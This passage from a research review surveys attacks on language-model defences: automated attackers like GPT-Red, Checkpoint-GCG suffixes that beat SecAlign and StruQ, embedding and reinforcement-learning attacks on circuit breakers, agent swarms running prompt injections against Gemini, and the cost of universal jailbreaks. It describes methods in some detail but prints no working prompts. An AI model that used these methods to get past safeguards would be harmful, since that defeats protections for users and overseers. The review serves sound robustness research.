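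### People against programs

The human participants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that they and the search both covered, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. The gap is much smaller for individuals. Nasr and colleagues identify three participants who attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

Automated attackers have since overtaken people in at least one setting. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attack model of the same name, which OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning of one of its main models. They took scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, removed the injections that people had written, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it had to submit an attack without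 testing it, and beat them when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did better still. The researchers add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

GPT-Red also attacks in readable text. One of the attacks it discovered was a search result written to look like the target model's own reasoning, which the target continued as its own.

### Suffixes that the ordinary attack missed

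Two of the defences that fail against readable text also fail against suffixes, as Yang and colleagues showed with their attack, Checkpoint-GCG. It works through versions of the model saved during the protective fine-tuning, starting each search from the suffix that worked on the previous version. Neighbouring versions differ only slightly, so a suffix that works on one is usually close to a suffix that works on the next.

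Ordinary GCG succeeded 6 percent of the time against Llama 3 8B with the SecAlign defence. Across three models, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded up to 96 percent of the time against SecAlign and up to 100 percent against StruQ, an earlier defence. Extra computation does not explain the difference, because ordinary GCG barely improved when Yang and colleagues gave it as many total steps per case as Checkpoint-GCG.

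In a repeat of the comparison on 20 cases with varied injected instructions, Checkpoint-GCG solved 16 and ordinary GCG solved 3 with the same number of steps. A working suffix therefore existed in at least 16 cases, and ordinary GCG found one in at most 19 percent of the cases where one existed. In the notation used earlier, SecAlign had lowered $d$ far more than $r$.

Without the saved versions, the attack still succeeded in 18 of 20 cases, using 51 substitutes blended from the weights of the original and defended models. Yang and colleagues also optimized a single suffix on ten prompts. It worked on 75.3 percent of 198 new prompts to the same model, and on 63.9 percent when they moved it unchanged to Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model that the search had not used. Suffixes from ordinary GCG worked on none in either test. Transfer depended on the models being closely related,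 since suffixes built on Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B.

StruQ was weak in both ways. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, which produced readable text, succeeded against it in every case they tried.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a defence that acts on a model's internal state instead of its replies. Training changes the model's representations of harmful content until they point in a direction unrelated to the original one. Even if an attack gets the model to begin a harmful reply, the altered representations should stop it from continuing.

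The developers of circuit breakers reported low success rates even for attacks that could choose the input embeddings freely. This was surprising because, in image research, the failure of an unlimited attack had been a warning sign that the attack was poorly designed. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack, which raised its success rate from 15.7 percent on one protected model and 9.6 percent on the other to 100 percent on both.

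Schwinn's attack used an unrealistically strong threat model, feeding the models vectors that no typed text can produce. As with images, this left open whether any text would work. A year later, Nasr and colleagues showed that it could, when their reinforcement-learning attack used readable text to break circuit breakers on 100 percent of HarmBench requests. GCG with its usual loss had succeeded on only 10 percent of requests to a Chameleon model with the same kind of protection. The embedding attack was therefore early and correct evidence that this defence was weak, although someone who looked only at the GCG result could have concluded that it was sound.

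### Defence developers who attack their own work

Developers of broken defences have rarely replied publicly. Schwinn thanks the developers of circuit breakers for helping with the re-evaluation, which suggests a cooperative exchange. The clearer response is that many new papers now test their defences with attacks fitted to them, though these attacks vary a lot in strength.

*RAISED* (2026) trained agents to resist prompt injection and then ran a published reinforcement-learning attack on them. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack never succeeded, so it had no signal to learn from. The paper notes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks.

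Other tests look stronger than they are. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents a detector that reduces the model's internal representations to ranked lists. On Llama 2, the detector still caught 85 percent of attack prompts on average against three versions of GCG fitted to it. But a ranking has no usable gradient, so the attacks had to optimize rough substitutes. Several image defences looked robust for the same reason until attacks with better substitutes broke them. GCG is also a poor test of any defence on Llama 2, because it misses many inputs that other attacks find.

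*MINE* (2026) removes passages that seem irrelevant to the user's question. Its developers planted two on-topic injections at opposite ends of each document, to give the attacker two chances of getting past the filter. The attack succeeded 4.76 percent of the time on one set of documents and 23.20 percent on another. The developers designed it with full knowledge of the defence, but it was a single attack design, and they were testing their own filter.

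*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) used a fitted version of GCG to get past JBShield, a detector that looks for two signals in the model's representations and had a reported attack success rate of zero in some settings. The researchers then built a replacement that checks for consistency across several layers. Their best attack on the replacement, made with full knowledge of how it works, succeeded 7 percent of the time. Nobody outside the team appears to have tried to break it yet.

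The most informative of these tests trained a new attacker for every defended model. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of teaching a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. Output training has the model imitate its own reply to the plain request. Activation training instead matches the internal state $h$ in every layer $\ell$, at the last few tokens $t$ before the reply begins:

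$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(p_{\text{disguised}})_{\ell,t} - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{plain}})_{\ell,t} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta$ is the one in training. Those last tokens, usually about six, belong to the chat format and are the same in both prompts, so the method does not depend on where the attacker's text sits.

On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a developer who relied on a static test would have picked the defence that was weaker against a fitted attack. One static set of prompt injections succeeded 4.4 percent of the time after output training and 29.6 percent after activation training. The fitted attacker succeeded 57.4 percent of the time after output training and 37.0 percent after activation training.

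Activation training did much better against jailbreaks. The fitted attacker succeeded nearly every time on all five undefended models, but almost never on three of them after the training. This is progress against an attacker that learns, though an attacker trained by reinforcement can also fail because it has too few early successes to learn from, as happened with *RAISED*. Neither method held up against fitted prompt injection on Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small model from Google.

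### Models trained against strong attackers

Nasr and colleagues drew one positive lesson from research on images, which is that adversarial training gives real robustness when the attacks adapt during training. OpenAI has come closest to doing this for text at a large scale. It trained an attacker, GPT-Red, and a varied group of defending models against each other. The attacker was rewarded for successful prompt injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. A larger group forced it to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

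OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had produced. In the competition scenarios, which were not part of that training, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adjust its attacks, but it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. None of the original human attacks from the competition still worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. On the held-out attacks and tasks meant to be hardest, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

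The 4 percent figure comes from attacks by GPT-Red, whose output GPT-5.6 had trained on, so it could overstate robustness as R2D2's 6 percent did. That risk is smaller for GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red adapts to its target and its attacks are far more varied than GCG's suffixes. But a test with a different strong attacker would be better evidence.

Google DeepMind has published a test that shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work on each injection in eight teams of two. The agents shared notes, looked up the best attempts so far, and could make 320 queries in total. In each of 100 scenarios, the injection had to make the target call a particular tool that had nothing to do with the user's task. The table gives the attack success rate with two different models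 running the agents:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

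Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly robust at 150 queries when the attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash or either of two older models. These attackers found no working injections, though such injections existed in at least 34 of the 100 scenarios. Attacks that people had written for an earlier competition would have been nearly as misleading, since they succeed less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models.

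Under the same strong attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 scenarios, while the three open models resisted in one each. Models can therefore become substantially harder to attack, and a better attack reduces that improvement but does not eliminate it.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless tool calls as goals to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises harm. A model might refuse a dangerous action that arrived in the same way. They also switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller test with those protections on and with malicious goals from AgentDojo, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. But the swarm had only 25 queries, so the low rate cannot be credited to the protections alone.

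### Checks outside the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to resist the attack eventually failed. The only one that did not fail used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works when the developer knows exactly what must not appear in a reply, so it could not recognise harmful advice in the same way.

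Another approach, used in a system called CaMeL, has the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues did not test such defences because the design prevents most of their attacks from succeeding. They note that the approach suits only some tasks and makes agents noticeably less useful, since many tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a standard test for CaMeL and similar systems, in which attackers know the rules and try to forge the labels that mark a text's origin. According to the paper, nobody knew as of June 2026 whether these systems would withstand a strong, optimized attack of that kind.

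## Whether the cost of an attack counts as robustness

A strong attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon after weaker ones had failed. Researchers disagree about whether the extra effort needed to break such a model counts as robustness.

One side argues that a single working attack refutes a claim of robustness, however hard the attack is to carry out. By that standard, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware is not secure, because almost any attacker has access to that much computing. The attacker may also need to do the work only once, since other people can copy a finished jailbreak for free.

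Those who count cost as robustness point to the rest of computer security. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that security engineers rate a system by its work factor, the computation needed to break it. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys. Trying them all would break it, but nobody has enough computers to do so. Real attackers have budgets and want a return on what they spend, so making an attack more expensive can deter them even if a working input exists. The evaluation budget that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023 rests on the same idea.

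OpenAI has adopted the second position for its own products. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it accepts that some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, probably exist for any deep-learning model, but it wants finding one to take considerable time and effort. It also argues that severe harm would require repeated help over many steps. Because it may suspend accounts that keep trying, attackers risk losing their access as well as the money they spend on computing.

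The more work an attack takes, the stronger the argument for counting that work as robustness. Breaking a cipher takes an astronomical amount of work, far more than researchers have measured for attacks on language models.

### Counting an attacker's operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, which depend much less on the hardware than running time does. A model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. One step of their GCG attack costs

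$$c = (128 + 3) \cdot 2N L_{\text{opt}} + 2N L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

The first term covers 128 candidate suffixes and one gradient, which is counted as three more passes over a prompt of $L_{\text{opt}}$ tokens. The second covers writing a reply of $L_{\text{gen}}$ tokens. The third covers a judge with $N_J$ parameters that reads $L_J$ tokens. An attack that only inserts the request into a ready-made template needs just the last two terms.

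They then plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations per request. A made-up example shows why the whole curve is useful. Suppose two models of the same size are attacked in the same way, and each attempt takes 30 trillion operations. On model A, every attempt at any request has a 5 percent chance of success, so the success rate after $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.95^n$. On model B, 40 percent of requests succeed at the first attempt and the rest never do.

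| Attempts per request | Operations allowed | Success on model A | Success on model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 trillion | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 300 trillion | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 3,000 trillion | 99% | 40% |

A test with ten attempts would rate the two models as equally robust. An attacker with little money would do better against B, while a patient attacker would do better against A. In the earlier notation, $r$ is 1 for model A and 0.4 for model B, and a larger budget raises only $d$.

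Ehghaghi and colleagues also summarise each curve by the computation needed to reach 50 percent success. That measure would be misleading here too, because success against Model B never reaches 50 percent. The model would count as needing infinite computation to attack, although two in five requests succeed immediately.

Curves for real models cross as well. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of the small open model Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. Against PAIR, the original was more robust at very low budgets, but the safety-trained version was more robust at higher ones. After ten attempts, PAIR had succeeded on 98 percent of requests to the original and 75 percent of requests to the safety-trained version.

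The success rates of other attacks level off early. Suffixes optimized on a model with half a billion parameters worked on 15 percent of requests to Qwen3-8B, and further optimization on the small model hardly helped, so an attacker would need a different method to succeed more often.

### Large models and cheap templates

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests. Attacking the larger models with GCG took much more compute, but templates still took little and were almost as successful.

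| Model | GCG, success after 10 steps | GCG, trillion operations to reach 50% | Templates, success after 10 attempts | Templates, trillion operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

The cost of GCG rose twentyfold, but much of that is because every pass through a larger model takes more arithmetic. With the typical text lengths in the paper, one GCG step takes about 45 trillion operations on the smallest model and 220 trillion on the largest. That accounts for a factor of about five, and the need for more steps accounts for the remaining factor of four. (The smallest model's 20.0 trillion is less than one full step, so the lowest figures presumably come from interpolation.)

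On the 7B model, 400 trillion operations are enough for only about two GCG steps, each of which changes one token. GCG had therefore succeeded on half of the requests after changing at most two of the suffix's 20 tokens. Optimization can hardly explain that success rate, so the model may have been close to answering many of these requests anyway, or the judge may have been too lenient. The longest runs tested 1,280 candidates, compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well larger models would withstand a full search.

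The judge also inflates the compute estimate for templates. It has 8 billion parameters, and by the same formula it accounts for about 90 percent of the compute for a template attempt on the 7B model. An attacker who reads the replies themselves does not need a judge. Without one, a GCG step on that model takes about 50 times as much compute as a template attempt, instead of about six times.

The computation needed for an attack also varied between kinds of harm. On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, templates needed roughly five times as much computation to reach 50 percent success on harassment as on cybercrime. For some subjects, including cybercrime, the extra safety training made the model easier to exploit per operation than the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that uneven training data is the cause, since some safety datasets contain over three times as many examples of one harm as of another.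 An attack on a particular subject can therefore need much less computation than the average across subjects.

More training did not always increase the effort an attack required, either. Templates succeeded on 50 percent of requests to Tulu 3 8B after its first stage of fine-tuning, and on 90 percent after two further stages.

Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, which they expect would make the models look less robust. They also count every success equally, whatever it is worth to the attacker. All the attacks in the experiment took very little compute. The GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. When an attack takes so little compute, needing twenty times as much is unlikely to deter anyone.

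### What more computation does for each side

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, has studied how robustness changes as models, attacks and defences grow. The 2025 version of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests used classifiers, because a wrong label clearly means the attack succeeded and even very small models can do the task.

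Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. But on spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Pythia models took more attack steps to fool, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

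The one test with chat models did show steady improvement with size, which the paper attributes to their safety training. The earlier research it cites is mixed. Ganguli and colleagues found larger models somewhat harder for people to attack, while Anil and colleagues found that attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often worked better on larger models.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more total computation.

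To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how much attack computation $A$ was needed for a 2 percent success rate on spam detection after the defender had spent $D$ on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship was roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = k D^{s}$$

The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. At a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender used 100 times as much computation, the attacker would need only 10 times as much.

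The slope alone does not determine whether the attacker or the defender uses more computation in total, though, because the defender trains once, while these attacks started afresh on every input. Larger models also took more computation to attack for a given amount of training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. The paper presents this as a possibility, extrapolated from small classifiers and one kind of attack.

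The trained models also had a familiar weakness. They had learned from attacks that placed text at the end of the input. Larger models resisted fairly well when the text moved slightly earlier, but no model resisted reliably when it moved to the front. More training had made one form of attack harder, but an attacker could switch to another.

### How long experts need

Outsiders cannot count the operations inside a commercial system, so testers often report hours of expert work instead. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in late 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, described an improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The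 Institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

The Institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version.

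The expert effort needed for an attack rose sharply during 2025, but the 2026 figure of six hours is no higher than the 2025 peak of seven. Progress may still have continued, because the figures may cover different subjects and testers improve with practice. A target that took six hours in 2026 may therefore be harder than one that took seven in 2025.

The longest times also apply only to the subjects that companies protect most. On one model, Davies reports about 5 hours for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. Scores on capability tests explained less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, which fits FAR.AI's finding that model size alone is not a reliable defence.

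### The model and the filters around it

A commercial system can resist an attack because the model refuses or because a separate filter blocks the exchange. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company mainly improved the filters for GPT-5.6, adding classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it put more work into the model's own refusals.

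The system card reports how often each model refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with the production filters switched off:

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The table overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. The prompts are also a static attack on Astra. Half of them came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

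OpenAI also ran attackers that adapt over several turns, and plotted the results against the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. The model passes at $n$ attempts only if it withstands all $n$. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

Even rare failures add up over many attempts. Astra withstood 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, Astra would have an 81 percent chance of withstanding 100 of them, compared with 2 percent for its predecessor, but only a 12 percent chance of withstanding 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since failures tend to cluster in particular scenarios. In a separate benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with safeguards enabled, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios for Astra and 27.0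 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that worked against the complete system of model and filters. One part of the search on Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the attacking models. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The attackers could see Astra's private reasoning and the filters' policies, so outsiders would probably have needed more effort.

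OpenAI had spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on the same kind of search for GPT-5.6. The figure for Astra is smaller, but it is a partial count and the search methods had become more efficient, so it does not mean that Astra was easier to break. Neither figure is the amount of compute needed to find one jailbreak.

Four private testing companies also attacked Astra with its filters on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To meet them, a jailbreak must both unlock forbidden help and leave the model capable enough to provide it. The card doesn't give a number of expert hours to compare with the six for GPT-5.5.

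Stronger safeguards had some drawbacks for legitimate users. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its filters refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99 to 95.3 percent.

### A price for each model

FAR.AI has also estimated what a jailbreak costs in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an expert. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects. The results for the four companies' flagship models in July 2026 were far apart:

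| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two prices, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds. If a search finds no successful attack in 1,000 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, so the researchers estimated what an attacker would have to spend at that rate.

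These tests used the companies' ordinary interfaces, so they measured the models together with any filters. The filters probably explain much of GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect result, since the model alone refused few of OpenAI's hardest biology prompts. However, those prompts were different from the ones in these tests, and OpenAI had selected them for difficulty.

The lower bound applies only to this random search. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that did obtain help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Other methods might therefore cost less than $14,000, and many criminal groups could afford that amount anyway.

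The automated judge may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. It missed 23.6 percent of real successes overall, so a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76 percent, barely above the threshold for counting as universal. In biology, where the judge missed more, the same jailbreak would score about 67 percent and fall below the threshold.

Whether making a model harder to attack protects anyone depends on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking dangerous instructions can choose the capable model that is easiest to break, and Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Strong safeguards on one model therefore do little to prevent misuse if a comparable model is easy to break. In a prompt injection, the victim has already chosen the model, so the attacker has to break that one, however difficult it is.
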